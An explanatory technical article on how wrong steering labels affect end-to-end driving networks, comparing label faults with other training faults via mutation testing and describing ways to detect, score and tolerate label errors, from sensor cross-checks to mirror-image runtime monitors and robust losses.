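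The study also shows why repeated training matters. When 5% or 10% of one class was relabelled, some individual photo networks lost more than 1% of their accuracy, but the group of 25 did not differ reliably from the original networks until 25% of the class was relabelled. An engineer who trained only one network at 5% might have blamed the labels for a drop in accuracy that was due to chance. The study did not introduce faults in the learning rate or the loss function, so it cannot show whether label faults are worse than either.

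### Rankings depend on the dose

Any ranking of faults depends on how much of each fault the researchers inject. In the *DeepCrime* experiment, the effect on the steering network became detectable when 12% of the whole dataset was removed, or when 18.75% of the labels in the middle bin of steering values were changed. If the steering values followed a normal distribution, that bin would hold 68% of the images, so the threshold for changed labels would be about 13% of the dataset, almost the same as for removed data. In real driving data the middle bin may be larger, which would raise the figure for labels somewhat.

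The same conversion has a bigger effect on the photo networks. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so relabelling 25% of one class changes only 2.5% of all labels. Deleting images from the whole dataset became detectable at 5% of images in one photo network and 50% in the other. Measured by the number of images affected, both networks were more sensitive to wrong labels than to missing images.

Faults in the data can at least be compared by the number of images they affect, but label faults and learning-rate faults have no common unit. Halving the learning rate is not equivalent to corrupting half the labels, and the training procedure provides no way to convert one into the other. Jahangirova and Tonella also tested faults injected into the finished network, and found that scrambling the incoming connections of 0.1% of the neurons detectably changed the steering. Neurons and labels are different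 units, so this result does not show that a scrambled neuron is 250 times as harmful as a wrong label.

One solution would be to inject each fault as often as it occurs in practice, but nobody seems to have measured how often steering labels are wrong or learning rates are badly chosen. Another would be to inject enough of each fault to raise the offline error by the same amount, then compare how the cars drive. That would show which faults harm driving more than offline tests indicate, but no published study seems to have done it for steering.

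Training time is one obstacle. Bojarski and colleagues report that training PilotNet to its best performance took about two weeks. At that rate, 40 trainings run one after another, 20 with a fault and 20 without, would take 80 weeks and test only one fault at one level. NVIDIA's own routine took much less time. The team added new data in small batches, trained a preliminary network each time and compared its results with those of the previous version. If performance fell, the team examined the new data more closely. This can catch a badly corrupted batch, but because each comparison involves only two networks, an unlucky training run can make good data look faulty, and a lucky one can hide a mild fault.

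Injecting faults into a finished network avoids retraining. *MUFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that produces mutants this way 61 times faster than DeepCrime. This method does not work for label faults, because labels affect a network only while it trains. An engineer could damage a finished network until it steered as badly as one trained on wrong labels, but would first have to know how wrong labels affect a network.

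### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Injecting a fair amount of each fault would still not help if the injected faults behaved differently from real mistakes. Panichella and Liem, in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, question how well mutation testing of neural networks matches conventional mutation testing. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared mutants, which contain injected faults, with real faults. They collected 86 reproducible real faults, 19 in training data and 67 in training programs, each with a corrected version. They injected faults into the corrected versions, trained every network five times and recorded which test inputs it got wrong.

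For each test input t, they calculated the share of the five runs in which the corrected network was right and the faulty one was wrong. Call this share M(t) for the mutant and F(t) for the real fault. Two measures compare them:

coupling = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) / Σ M(t)

similarity = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) / Σ max(M(t), F(t))

Suppose the mutant gets three test inputs wrong in 80%, 20% and 0% of runs, and the real fault gets them wrong in 40%, 20% and 60%. The smaller values for each input add up to 0.6, the larger values to 1.6, and the mutant's values to 1.0. Coupling is 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6, so the inputs that reveal the mutant often reveal the real fault too. Similarity is only 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375, because the mutant never fails on the third input, where the real fault often does.

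Ahmed and colleagues found that DeepCrime's mutants had a median coupling at least as high as that of mutants made from already trained networks for 56 of the 86 faults, and a median similarity at least as high for 64. For the 19 data faults, the counts were 15 and 14. This supports injecting faults before training. But on a scale from 0 to 1, coupling was mostly between 0.25 and 0.75 and similarity mostly below 0.5, so the typical mutant only partly matched the real fault.

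The study is of limited use for judging faults in steering labels. Ahmed and colleagues excluded regression, the prediction of continuous values such as steering commands, and compared the mutants as a group without giving results for each operator. Their data faults included missing values, outliers and duplicates as well as wrong labels. They cleaned each faulty dataset with several automatic methods and treated the version that produced the best-performing network as correct, although some of its labels may still have been wrong.

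The mismatch may be larger for steering, because DeepCrime's label operator moves randomly selected images between coarse bins, while a car's sensors and software are likely to produce systematic errors, such as those from a camera delay or a wrong steering zero. DeepCrime's results therefore provide little evidence about such errors.

### Why label faults might still matter more

One argument for giving labels priority is that they define the task. Too few layers or a poor learning rate can make a network worse at the intended task, but wrong labels can train it to do a different task well. This argument is most convincing for systematic errors, because random errors can average out, and when only a few labels are wrong, the rest still define the task.

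A related argument is that training looks normal even when the labels are wrong. If every label has the same offset, the network can reproduce the labels perfectly, and its training error falls as low as it would with correct ones. Conflicting labels do raise the training error. On the 50-metre bend with 25% of the signs reversed, no single output can bring the mean squared error below 0.0003. But if such bends make up 2% of the dataset, they add only 0.000006 to the overall error, and an engineer who has never trained on clean labels has no lower error to compare it with.

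A learning rate that is far too high can do much more damage, but it is hard to overlook. Suppose the loss is a(w − w*)², where w is the only weight and w* is its best value. Each training step with learning rate η multiplies w − w* by 1 − 2ηa. If ηa is 0.1, the distance from w* shrinks by a fifth at every step. If ηa is 1.05, the factor is −1.1, and after 100 steps the weight is almost 14,000 times as far from w* as at the start. Real networks are more complicated, but they can diverge in the same way, and a network that has diverged cannot drive at all. DeepCrime's operator only lowers the learning rate, so its score for this fault leaves out the most destructive case.

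A slightly low learning rate may leave a network undertrained without any alarming sign in the training error, much as a mild label fault would. Severity and visibility therefore vary within each kind of fault as well as between kinds.

Changing a network's architecture doesn't repair wrong labels, and a larger network may even reproduce them more faithfully. Switching the loss function to absolute error can help. Architecture also can't supply scenes that the recordings lack, so this limit isn't unique to label faults.

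NVIDIA's demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017 shows how much it can matter when scenes are missing from the training data. The team had tuned its car with recordings of the course made during an unusually rainy spell. When the sun came out, the car drove worse, and after workers changed the fences and banners around the course, it failed to stay in its lanes. Retraining with the new lighting and surroundings solved both problems. Bojarski and colleagues mention no wrong labels in this episode. The team also had failures from mislabelled segments, so its experience supports taking both faults seriously but does not show which is worse.

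The strongest reason to think label faults are worse is that the test labels may share them. Mutation studies cannot measure this effect, because they inject wrong labels into the training data and leave the test labels alone. Their test sets are therefore better at detecting label faults than a company's own test set would be if its labels came from the same faulty sensor as the training labels. Training and test data can also lack the same scenes, such as sunny days. A new recording made on a sunny day would expose that gap, but more recordings made with the same miscalibrated steering sensor would not expose the wrong labels.

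### Severity and ease of detection

Training faults differ in how dangerous they are and in how easy they are to detect, so one ranking cannot cover both. By the earlier calculation, a constant curvature error of 0.001 can put a car 80 centimetres off centre at 20 metres per second. Measured against correct test labels, the same error adds only 0.000001 to the mean squared error of an otherwise perfect network. A wrong loss function may spoil nine outputs in ten, but that is easy to detect, so engineers would not put the network in a car.

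Among the detectable faults in the *DeepCrime* steering network, a label fault was the hardest to reveal. With 18.75% of the most common bin relabelled, each image had a very low probability of exposing the fault. The researchers called a mutant (a network trained with a deliberate fault) redundant if the images that exposed some harder mutant would expose it too. By that definition, 37 of the 40 detectable mutants were redundant, but only 7 were when the researchers left out the one with this label fault.

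This does not mean that label faults are always the hardest to detect. The search looks for the mildest detectable dose of each fault, so it should find barely detectable mutants. A slightly milder cut in the learning rate might have been just as hard to detect. The search stops at a different distance from the true detection limit for each fault, and chance affects which mutant is closest to its limit.

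Detection also depends on which images are in the test set. Humbatova and colleagues made a weak test set for the steering network from the 1,000 of its 2,432 test images on which the original network's error varied most between training runs. They compared it with the full set on the mutants that the training images could reveal, leaving out operators whose results were too uncertain. The full set scored 77% and the weak set scored zero. A fault makes no reliable difference on images where a sound network is already erratic, so adding more such images would not have helped much.

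Arrieta, Valle Entrena and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Deep Learning Faults Affect AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Operation?*, used DeepCrime's operators to create faulty networks for a mobile robot. Their preliminary results suggest that the faults were harder to detect when the robot was operating than when the network was tested offline. The abstract does not give the robot's task, the operators and doses used, or the results for each operator, so it does not show whether label changes differed from the other faults.

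Extra variation in the robot's scores could explain the result. Suppose a fault raises the average offline error by one standard deviation of the variation between training runs, so d is 1. About 17 networks in each group would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On the robot, the starting position, the floor and the battery charge also affect the score. If they add variation with twice the standard deviation of retraining, the total standard deviation is √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 times the original. The same average difference then gives a d of 0.45, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 80 networks in each group. Feedback could also reduce the average difference if the robot corrects its own course.

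The finding seems to contradict Haq and colleagues, whose closed-loop tests exposed many failures that offline tests had missed, but the two studies measured different things. Haq and colleagues checked whether a given network drove acceptably, whereas Arrieta and colleagues checked whether a fault in the network could be detected. A robot may complete its task despite a fault, which makes the fault hard to detect and, on that task, not very severe. The same fault could still matter on a faster robot or in a sharper bend. A car may also leave its lane in closed loop with or without the fault, in which case the test reveals a serious problem but no evidence that wrong labels caused it.

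## How can wrong labels be found?

Engineers can compare a steering label with other measurements from the same drive, or with the output of a trained network. Other measurements are good for finding faults that affect a whole recording, such as a wrong zero point for the steering angle, while a trained network is better at finding scattered mistakes, such as a few lane changes labeled as lane keeping.

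### Checks that need no trained network

Many cars carry a gyroscope that measures yaw rate, which is how fast the car's direction changes. Dividing the yaw rate by the car's speed gives the curvature of its path, which can be compared with the label. A car turning at 0.15 radians per second while travelling at 15 metres per second follows a path with a curvature of 0.15/15 = 0.01 per metre, so its label should be about 0.01. No published study seems to have measured how many faults this comparison catches in driving data, so what follows is calculation.

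Both sensors jitter, so one mismatched frame proves little. Over a whole recording, software can fit a straight line:

label = s × (yaw rate / speed) + b

For correct labels, s is 1 and b is 0. If the steering scale is 10% too high and every label is also 0.001 too high, true curvatures of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 appear in the file as 0.001, 0.012 and 0.023, and the fit gives s = 1.1 and b = 0.001. If only the sign is reversed, s is −1.

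The gyroscope can have a zero error of its own. If it reads 0.01 radians per second on a straight road, the calculated curvature is wrong by 0.001 per metre at 10 metres per second and by 0.0005 per metre at 20. A wrong steering zero adds the same curvature at every speed, so recordings at several speeds can distinguish the two errors. The gyroscope should also read zero when the car is stationary, so any other reading then is its zero error.

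The comparison needs a label that did not come from the gyroscope. Bojarski and colleagues calculated the car's motion from inertial sensors (which include gyroscopes), wheel measurements and GPS. The steering angle or the camera would be a more independent reference for a path label calculated this way.

Cross-correlation can find a time lag between two signals. Software slides one signal along the other, multiplies the values that line up and adds the products. The sum is highest where the signals match best. Suppose a short bend appears in the yaw rate as curvatures of 1, 2 and 1 (in hundredths) in frames 3 to 5, and in the labels as the same values in frames 5 to 7. With no shift, the sum is 1. Moving the labels one frame earlier gives 4, two frames gives 6 and three gives 4. The best match is at two frames, so at ten frames a second the labels are 0.2 seconds late.

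Comparing the steering log with the gyroscope log shows any lag between them. A small lag is normal, because a car takes a moment to respond to its steering. Both logs could also be late relative to the camera. Distant scenery moves left across the picture when the car turns right, so software can check the camera's timing by correlating the speed of that movement with the yaw rate from the gyroscope. The recording has to include bends, because on a straight road neither signal changes. Running the check at the start and end of a recording shows whether the clocks drifted apart.

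NVIDIA checked its fleet's recordings in two stages. A quick review in the field caught basic problems such as a sensor that was not recording, and a detailed check in the cloud covered things like time stamps. Bojarski and colleagues mention that data could take several weeks to reach the cloud, so a car with a faulty clock could have kept recording in the meantime.

Range checks catch labels that no car could follow. A car's sideways acceleration is its speed squared times the curvature of its path, so a curvature label of 0.02 per metre at 30 metres per second implies 18 metres per second squared. That is nearly twice the acceleration of gravity and beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. The same label at 5 metres per second implies only 0.5 metres per second squared, so the limit on curvature has to depend on speed.

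Driving around a closed loop is another way to check sign and offset. Multiplying each curvature by the distance driven in that frame and adding the results gives the total change in direction. One clockwise lap should total 6.28 radians, a full turn to the right. If the sign is reversed, the total is −6.28. If the steering zero is off by 0.001 per metre, the total for a one-kilometre lap is off by one radian, or 57 degrees, although the error in any single frame is too small to notice.

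The steering labels for an image and its mirrored copy should add up to zero. If a program doesn't reverse the sign, they add up to twice the original label, so testing a few images of sharp bends is enough to find the mistake.

When training images are shifted by warping software, both the software and the labels need to be checked. To check the software, Bojarski and colleagues took a picture from each of two known camera positions, applied the software's correction for the move, subtracted one picture from the other, and checked whether the difference was close to zero. The recovery labels need to be checked separately, by calculating them from the known shift and the speed.

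None of these comparisons can show whether the driver steered well. If a driver drifts onto the hard shoulder, the readings from the steering sensor, the gyroscope and the camera still match. They also match when a labeller gives an accurately recorded lane change the wrong tag.

### NVIDIA's "bad apples" procedure

NVIDIA's team used a trained network to look for such mistakes, after several labellers had checked one another's work. The best labellers became quality-assurance staff. The team then followed these steps:

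1. Run a trained PilotNet on newly labelled recordings.
2. Flag the segments where its path differs greatly from the label.
3. Have the most experienced labellers look at each flagged segment.
4. Relabel the segments that turn out to be wrong.
5. Retrain with the new data and compare the results, using the batch-by-batch routine described earlier.

Bojarski and colleagues called this "bad appling", after the saying that one bad apple spoils the barrel. The network only flags segments for people to review, and the labellers decide whether the network or the label is wrong. The description of the procedure doesn't give the threshold for a large difference or the number of flagged segments that had wrong labels. It therefore shows that an industrial team found the method worth using, but not how well it works.

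The team also watched how performance changed as the training set grew. Performance should keep improving, but it often levelled off. A network that is too small can cause this, which the team could test by training a larger one. Often the cause was corrupt training data, and once the team fixed the fault, performance rose again before levelling off at a higher value. Such a plateau suggests that it is worth searching for wrong labels, but it doesn't show which labels are wrong.

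### What a search finds and what it leaves

Precision is the share of reviewed labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong labels that the search finds. In an invented dataset of 100,000 frames, 1,000 have wrong labels. A network flags the 2,000 frames with the largest disagreements, and reviewers find 700 wrong labels among them, so precision is 35% and recall is 70%.

- Precision is 700/2,000 = 35%.
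- Recall is 700/1,000 = 70%.
- After correction, 300 wrong labels remain, or 0.3% of the dataset instead of 1%.

A random sample of 2,000 frames would have contained about 20 wrong labels, so the network helped the reviewers find 35 times as many. But the engineers know only the precision. To calculate recall, they would also need the total number of wrong labels in the dataset, which is 1,000 in this example. They could estimate that total by checking a random sample of the unflagged frames.

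The remaining 0.3% may also be concentrated in one kind of scene. If all 300 wrong labels have reversed steering signs and fall among 2,000 frames of sharp bends, 15% of those frames are still labeled wrongly. By the averaging formula, the network would learn 1 − 2 × 0.15 = 70% of the correct steering command on sharp bends.

Reviewers who can't check every label should start with the ones most likely to matter. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025) describes a method for checking survey answers such as a company's turnover. The method separately estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong and how large the error is likely to be, then sends the answers with the highest scores to reviewers first. In a pilot with Spanish business data, focusing on high scores made checking more efficient.

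In steering, a label with a 50% chance of being wrong by 0.002 would have an expected error of 0.001. A label with a 10% chance of a reversed sign on the 50-metre bend, an error of 0.04, would have an expected error of 0.004, so it would rank higher. The ranking doesn't account for how dangerous an error would be where it occurs, so engineers would have to add that as a separate weight.

### Scoring steering labels

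A network trained on a wrong label may reproduce it, as the photo classifier of Choi and colleagues did with nearly all of its wrong labels. The predictions used to check labels should therefore come from a network that has not trained on those labels.

NVIDIA's procedure meets this condition because the recordings are new. For a dataset already in use, engineers can divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four and predict the labels of the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every label an independent prediction. Each part should consist of whole drives, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

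The simplest score for a continuous label is the residual, the distance between label and prediction. Zhou, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Errors in a Numerical Response via any Regression Model*, give three reasons why a residual can be large. The label may be wrong, the network may have trained on too few similar examples, or the correct value may vary a lot between similar examples. They therefore divide the residual by two estimates of uncertainty:

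score = |y − f(x)| / (u(x) + σ(x))

Here u is the spread of predictions from several models, each trained on a different random resample of the data. It is large where examples are scarce. Another model predicts σ, the typical size of the residual for each kind of input, which is large where correct values vary.

Suppose a label on a straight road differs from the prediction by 0.004 and u + σ is 0.001, so its score is 4. At a fork where some drivers go left and others right, a label differs by 0.01, but u + σ is also 0.01, so its score is 1. Reviewers would check the label on the straight road first, even though the label at the fork has the larger residual. In an artificial dataset that Zhou and colleagues built with both kinds of uncertainty, this score identified 19 of 27 errors and the residual alone identified 6.

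Wrong labels also distort the model used to find them. Zhou and colleagues therefore remove the worst-scoring 1% of the data, then 2%, and so on, and retrain each time. They keep the model that best predicts all the labels, including those they removed. If they tested only on the remaining data, the fit would improve with every deletion, even after the errors were gone.

Retraining a driving network this many times takes a lot of computing time. If one training takes time T, the method takes F × (2 + B) × T, where F is the number of filtering steps and B is the number of resampled models. With four steps, ten resampled models and the two weeks that PilotNet needed for full training, the method would take 96 weeks. Engineers could shorten this by using a smaller network or running several trainings at once.

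Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on five datasets with known errors, none of them from driving. One dataset simulated laboratory measurements of DNA, and 4.66% of its values were wrong. Filtering removed 18% of the data and cut the error rate to 0.07%. Based on these figures, about three quarters of the removed values were correct.

The dataset most like the output of a faulty steering sensor held carbon monoxide readings from a cheap device, which the researchers compared with readings from a certified instrument. Filtering removed 7% of the readings but reduced the share that were wrong only from 5.13% to 4.89%. About 8% of the removed readings were wrong, hardly more than in a random selection. The cheap device was prone to drift, and a model trained on drifting values may learn the drift as if it were real.

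Small errors are harder to find than large ones. In a simple simulation with 10% of the values wrong, filtering by the plain residual left 2.6% wrong when each error was three units, but 8.0% when each was one unit. For steering, such a search is more likely to find a reversed sign in a sharp bend than a zero error of 0.001.

Zhou and colleagues also tried scores that ignore part of the information. They measured each score by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The plain residual averaged 0.42 across their datasets. Sorting the values into ten bins and using a method designed for categories gave 0.31, which suggests that engineers should not divide steering values into left, straight and right before they search for wrong labels. Flagging values only because they were unusual gave 0.19.

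### Errors that the network has learned

A search by disagreement becomes less reliable as the share of wrong labels in one kind of scene rises. If 25% of the labels for the 50-metre bend have their signs reversed, a network trained with squared error predicts 0.01. The correct labels then have a residual of 0.01 and the reversed ones 0.03, so the reversed ones still stand out. At 50%, the network predicts zero and every label has a residual of 0.02. Above 50%, the search flags the correct labels.

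If every label has the same offset and a network learns it perfectly, the residuals are zero everywhere and don't reveal the error. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical procedure can detect systematically biased errors. This is true when the whole dataset shares a fault, but engineers may be able to detect a fault in one car if they know which car made each recording.

Suppose one of four cars records every curvature 0.001 too high. If engineers train a network on data from the other three cars and use it to predict the faulty car's labels, those labels will be on average 0.001 higher than the predictions. If they leave out an accurate car instead, the faulty car supplies a third of the training data, so the accurate car's labels will be about 0.0003 lower than the predictions.

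If labels scatter by 0.004, a difference of 0.001 is invisible in any single frame but stands out in an average over 1,600 independent frames. The average has to include the residuals' plus and minus signs, because the scatter does not cancel in an average of absolute values. Engineers could also group residuals by recording day, labeller or software version. The groups have to cover comparable roads, because a car used mainly in the city might differ from the rest even if its labels are correct.

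### Choosing demonstrations by their effect on the robot

Engineers can estimate whether a training example makes the robot perform worse, rather than whether its label is wrong. An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a trained network would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight.

Suppose a network gives a single output θ for ten images of the same bend. Nine labels are 0.02 and the wrong one is −0.02, so training with squared error gives θ = 0.016. In this simple case, the influence function estimates that removing one of n labels, y, changes the output by (θ − y)/n. For the wrong label, that is 0.036/10 = 0.0036, which is close to the 0.004 by which the output would rise if the network were retrained without it.

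Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, apply this idea to whole demonstrations by a robot's operator. They train a network on all the demonstrations, let the robot attempt the task, and score each attempt 1 for success and −1 for failure. For every action in those attempts, they estimate how much each demonstration made the network more likely to choose it. A demonstration's score is

average over attempts of (outcome / number of steps) × sum of its influences on the actions

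A demonstration gets a low score if it encouraged the actions in failed attempts. The team then removes the lowest-scoring demonstrations, or adds the highest-scoring ones from a new batch, and trains again. The team used 100 attempts for each simulated task and 25 for each task with a real robot arm.

| Real-robot task | What limited the original network | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
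| Pull a book from a shelf | It relied on the background colour | 44% | 84% |
| Tuck a bin under a shelf | It had learned mainly a method that later failed | 0% | 84–88% |

In a third task, tying a knot around a cleat, selection raised the success rate by 38%, averaged over removing old demonstrations and adding new ones. Each success rate comes from 25 attempts, so the plausible ranges for the book task are roughly 27% to 63% before selection and 65% to 94% after. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

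These results show that removing accurate but unhelpful examples can improve a robot. They are not evidence about wrong labels, because every demonstration in the training sets had completed its task and the recorded actions matched what the operator did. The nearest evidence on wrong labels is the robot study mentioned earlier, in which replacing mismatched instructions raised the success rate.

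The benefit also depended on the task. In a simulated task where two arms hand over an object, a network trained on fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations beat a larger published network. For simple lifting, about 15% of the data was enough. On a third task, which needed a precise fit, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse.

Later work extends the method. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis that includes CUPID, derives the score for attempts of different lengths, which driving would need. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also ranks demonstrations by influence, and tests this on one simulated task and three real ones: grasping a banana, moving several objects and opening a cabinet. It keeps as many demonstrations as there are successful ones in the training set. The equivalent for a driving dataset would be the number of correct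 labels, which an engineer would rarely know.

Agia and colleagues report that scoring a full dataset takes about as much computing as training the network, and that the scores become noisy when there are few attempts. Their method also adds up the effects of individual demonstrations without accounting for how they interact. Failures are also rare in driving. By 2020, PilotNet steered about 500 kilometres on highways between human takeovers, so collecting 25 failures on the road would take about 12,500 kilometres of driving. A simulator could produce failures sooner, provided it does not share the training data's faults.

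### Rare manoeuvres that look like errors

A driver who swerves around a fallen ladder produces a label that differs sharply from those for other images of straight road. A network trained mostly on ordinary driving will predict steering straight ahead, so the swerve will rank near the top of the list of suspected errors.

In the invented dataset above, 1,300 of the 2,000 flagged frames had correct labels. Suppose 500 of those 1,300 show drivers avoiding obstacles, and the whole dataset has 600 such frames. Deleting all 2,000 flagged frames without review would lower the error rate from 1% to about 0.3%, but it would leave only 100 frames of drivers avoiding obstacles, or ten seconds of driving. The loss would barely change the score on an offline test, because such frames are just as rare in the test set.

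Abrecht and colleagues point out that rare events with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as frequent, milder ones. Standard training gives every example the same weight, regardless of severity. The few examples of a dangerous situation therefore have little effect on the average error, but they may be the only ones that show the network what to do.

The bin task in *CUPID* shows this problem on a real robot. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed sliding the bin into place, and one third showed picking it up first. Sliding stopped working when the team changed how weight was distributed in the bin. Two methods that scored demonstrations by quality rated the picking-up demonstrations lower because they varied more, and the resulting networks kept sliding the bin. The scores based only on the robot's success and failure favoured picking it up.

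That approach helps only if the test attempts include the rare situation. If no obstacle appears in any of the test drives, demonstrations of swerving get no credit for avoiding one, and the method may rank them as useless.

Dividing residuals by the uncertainty u keeps some rare manoeuvres, such as correct swerves, from being mistaken for label errors, because u is large where there are few similar images. Wrong labels in rare scenes get low scores for the same reason, so reviewers may never see a label with a reversed sign at an unusual junction.

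Reviewing frames before deleting them is a better safeguard. The gyroscope can confirm that the car swerved, which rules out a sensor fault, and a person can see the ladder in the video. NVIDIA's labellers already tagged special events such as avoiding an obstacle, so engineers could compare those frames with one another instead of with ordinary driving. If the label is wrong, correcting it keeps the scene in the dataset.

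### Mirroring the camera image while the car drives

Some label faults will get past all these searches, and engineers can look for their effects in the running system. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, describe a monitor that needs no correct labels. It mirrors each camera image, runs the driving network on the mirrored copy as well, and expects the opposite steering command. The score is the distance from that expectation:

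score = |f(x) + f(mirrored x)|

The car follows only the command for the real image. Four other checks in the monitor darken the image, change its contrast, add noise or blur it, and the command should stay the same each time. To avoid alarms from single frames, the monitor combines the scores of the last ten frames. It raises an alarm when the combined score is more than 10% above the highest value from a set of normal laps.

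The team tested the monitor on a small four-wheeled rover that followed a track of coloured tape indoors at up to 0.4 metres per second. To make faulty networks, it used three of DeepCrime's mutation operators, chosen because earlier tests had found their effects detectable but not too obvious or redundant:

- a learning rate ten times too low or too high
- noise in 15% or 25% of the pixels in the training images
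- random steering labels on 15% or 20% of the images

The team trained ten networks for each of these six settings and picked among them at random for each recording. It collected five recordings per setting on each of two circuits, and every recording ended with the rover off the track. The paper combines the results for the three kinds of fault, but the mirror check raised an alarm in all 60 recordings, including the 20 with wrong labels. In normal laps, it gave no false alarms on one circuit and three on the other, a rate the paper puts at 10%.

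Speed also matters for a monitor. On the rover, detection stayed almost as good when the alarm had to come four seconds before the rover left the track. The mirror check runs the network only one extra time per image, and the rover's own computer could keep up with ten images a second.

The simulation results were more mixed, which suggests that a check that works well with one network may work poorly with another. The team used recordings of 18 faulty versions of NVIDIA's DAVE-2 network driving in the Udacity simulator, where the car left the road 180 times. The contrast check raised an alarm before 88% of these failures and the mirror check before 43%, both with a false-alarm rate of 20%. The contrast check actually gave every pixel the same fixed colour saturation, though the paper calls this higher contrast. The paper doesn't explain why this exposed more faults than mirroring did.

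Monitors that examine only the images did badly on the rover. The best of them flagged 12% of the recordings with faulty networks on one circuit and 9% on the other. These monitors can miss faults because a network trained on wrong labels can misbehave on ordinary images. Measuring the disagreement among ten networks flagged 53% and 33%, but all ten had trained with the same fault and could make the same error.

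Ayerdi and colleagues also recorded faulty networks that still completed their laps. The mirror check raised an alarm in 53% of these recordings on one circuit and 23% on the other. They count these as false alarms because the rover stayed on the track. But the alarms would be useful to an engineer looking for bad training data, since the networks did have a fault. An alarm doesn't identify the cause, though, because a poor learning rate can trigger it as easily as wrong labels can.

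Algebra shows which label faults the mirror check can expose. Let g(x) be the correct command, so that g(mirrored x) = −g(x). If the network has learned a constant offset b, then

f(x) + f(mirrored x) = (g(x) + b) + (−g(x) + b) = 2b

and the score is 2|b|. If the network has learned commands that are too weak by the same factor a in both directions, then

f(x) + f(mirrored x) = a·g(x) − a·g(x) = 0

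and the score is zero, however weak the commands are. The table applies this to the 50-metre right-hand bend.

| What the network has learned | Output for the bend | Output for its mirror image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steering | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| An offset of 0.001 | 0.021 | −0.019 | 0.002 |
| All bends 20% too weak, as with 10% reversed signs | 0.016 | −0.016 | 0 |
| Only right-hand bends 50% too weak | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

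A delay that affects left and right bends equally also scores zero, because the network turns late in both directions. Random labels that average zero should weaken all commands equally and go undetected too, yet the rover's networks trained on random labels all triggered alarms. They had probably also learned irregular errors, for instance by memorising individual labels.

Small offsets can stay below the alarm threshold because even a sound network does not respond to mirrored images with perfect symmetry. If its highest score in normal laps is 0.004, the threshold is 0.0044, and an offset alone must exceed 0.0022 to set off an alarm. By the earlier calculation, an offset of 0.001 can put a car 80 centimetres off centre at 20 metres per second. Engineers could detect smaller offsets by averaging the signed values of f(x) + f(mirrored x) over thousands of frames, since irregular errors would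 mostly cancel and leave 2b, twice the offset.

The mirror check also requires a camera in the middle of the car and a manoeuvre that makes sense when mirrored, which overtaking usually does not. On a public road, even a network trained on perfect labels may respond to the mirrored traffic. If engineers have already trained the network on mirrored copies to cancel an offset, the check cannot detect the weak commands and delays that remain.

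## Can robust training or more data replace cleaning?

An hour of driving at ten frames a second produces 36,000 labels, which take 20 hours to review at two seconds each. A company might do better to record more driving or use a training method that tolerates errors. Both options work well against scattered errors if most labels for each kind of scene are right, but neither corrects an error that most labels for a kind of scene share.

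### The case against cleaning

Suppose the unreviewed labels for one kind of bend scatter randomly around the correct value with a standard deviation of 0.004, and a review would halve that to 0.002. Averaging four times as many unreviewed labels would give the same precision as averaging the reviewed ones. For a fleet that already records thousands of hours, collecting the extra labels may cost less than reviewing the originals.

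Image classifiers can tolerate much more noise than this. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled handwritten digit. Their network still classified more than 90% of the test digits correctly, although it needed a larger dataset. The correct label was still the most common one for each digit, at about 11% of the labels, compared with about 10% for each of the nine wrong digits.

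Choi and colleagues also replaced half of the digit labels at random. An ordinary network's accuracy peaked at 97.1% during training and ended at 95.9%, a much smaller drop than in the earlier test with 80% of the labels shuffled. An engineer without correctly labelled test pictures can't see the peak and so can't tell when to stop training.

In real data, mistakes often repeat the same wrong label, as when a labeller tags lane changes as lane keeping. The remedies below work less well when errors are concentrated in one wrong label than when they are spread across many.

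### What each remedy assumes

Robust losses limit the pull of labels that lie far from the network's output. Absolute error does this by targeting the median. Tukey's biweight loss goes further and ignores distant labels altogether. If r is the distance between label and output and c is a chosen limit, the label's pull is multiplied by

w = (1 − (r/c)²)² when r is below c, and 0 otherwise

A network that currently outputs 0.01 on the 50-metre bend, with 25% of the signs reversed, moves to the correct value of 0.02 if the loss ignores labels more than 0.025 from the output. The correct labels are 0.01 away and get a weight of about 0.71, while the reversed ones are 0.03 away and get none. But a correct label for a swerve around an obstacle can be just as far from the output, and the loss then ignores it too. The loss also does little about small errors. When the output is correct, a label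 that is 0.001 too large keeps more than 99% of its weight.

Choi and colleagues tested such a loss on the Boston house prices. On clean data, its typical error was 4.28, compared with 3.22 for a squared-error loss. When 20% of the prices were outliers, the errors were 8.08 and 7.51, respectively. These figures suggest that the loss discarded useful examples along with the bad ones.

Another remedy drops or gives less weight to examples on which the network has a high loss. Networks tend to fit correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so a high loss suggests a wrong label. Co-teaching, a method from 2018, trains two networks side by side, and each picks low-loss examples for the other to train on.

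A rule that drops the training examples with the highest losses can also remove correctly labelled steering data. Early in training, a network may output a steering angle near zero for every image. If 2% of the frames show sharp bends, their labels have the highest losses, and dropping the 2% of frames with the highest losses removes every sharp bend, correctly labelled or not. Applying the rule separately to each kind of scene avoids this, but wrong labels must still be a minority within each kind.

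Engineers who know how the labels went wrong can also reverse the effect. In the same bend, a network trained with squared error outputs (1 − 2p) times the correct command, so dividing its output of 0.01 by 1 − 2 × 0.25 recovers 0.02. The correction requires an accurate estimate of p for that kind of scene. An estimate of 15% instead of 25% gives a command of only 0.014.

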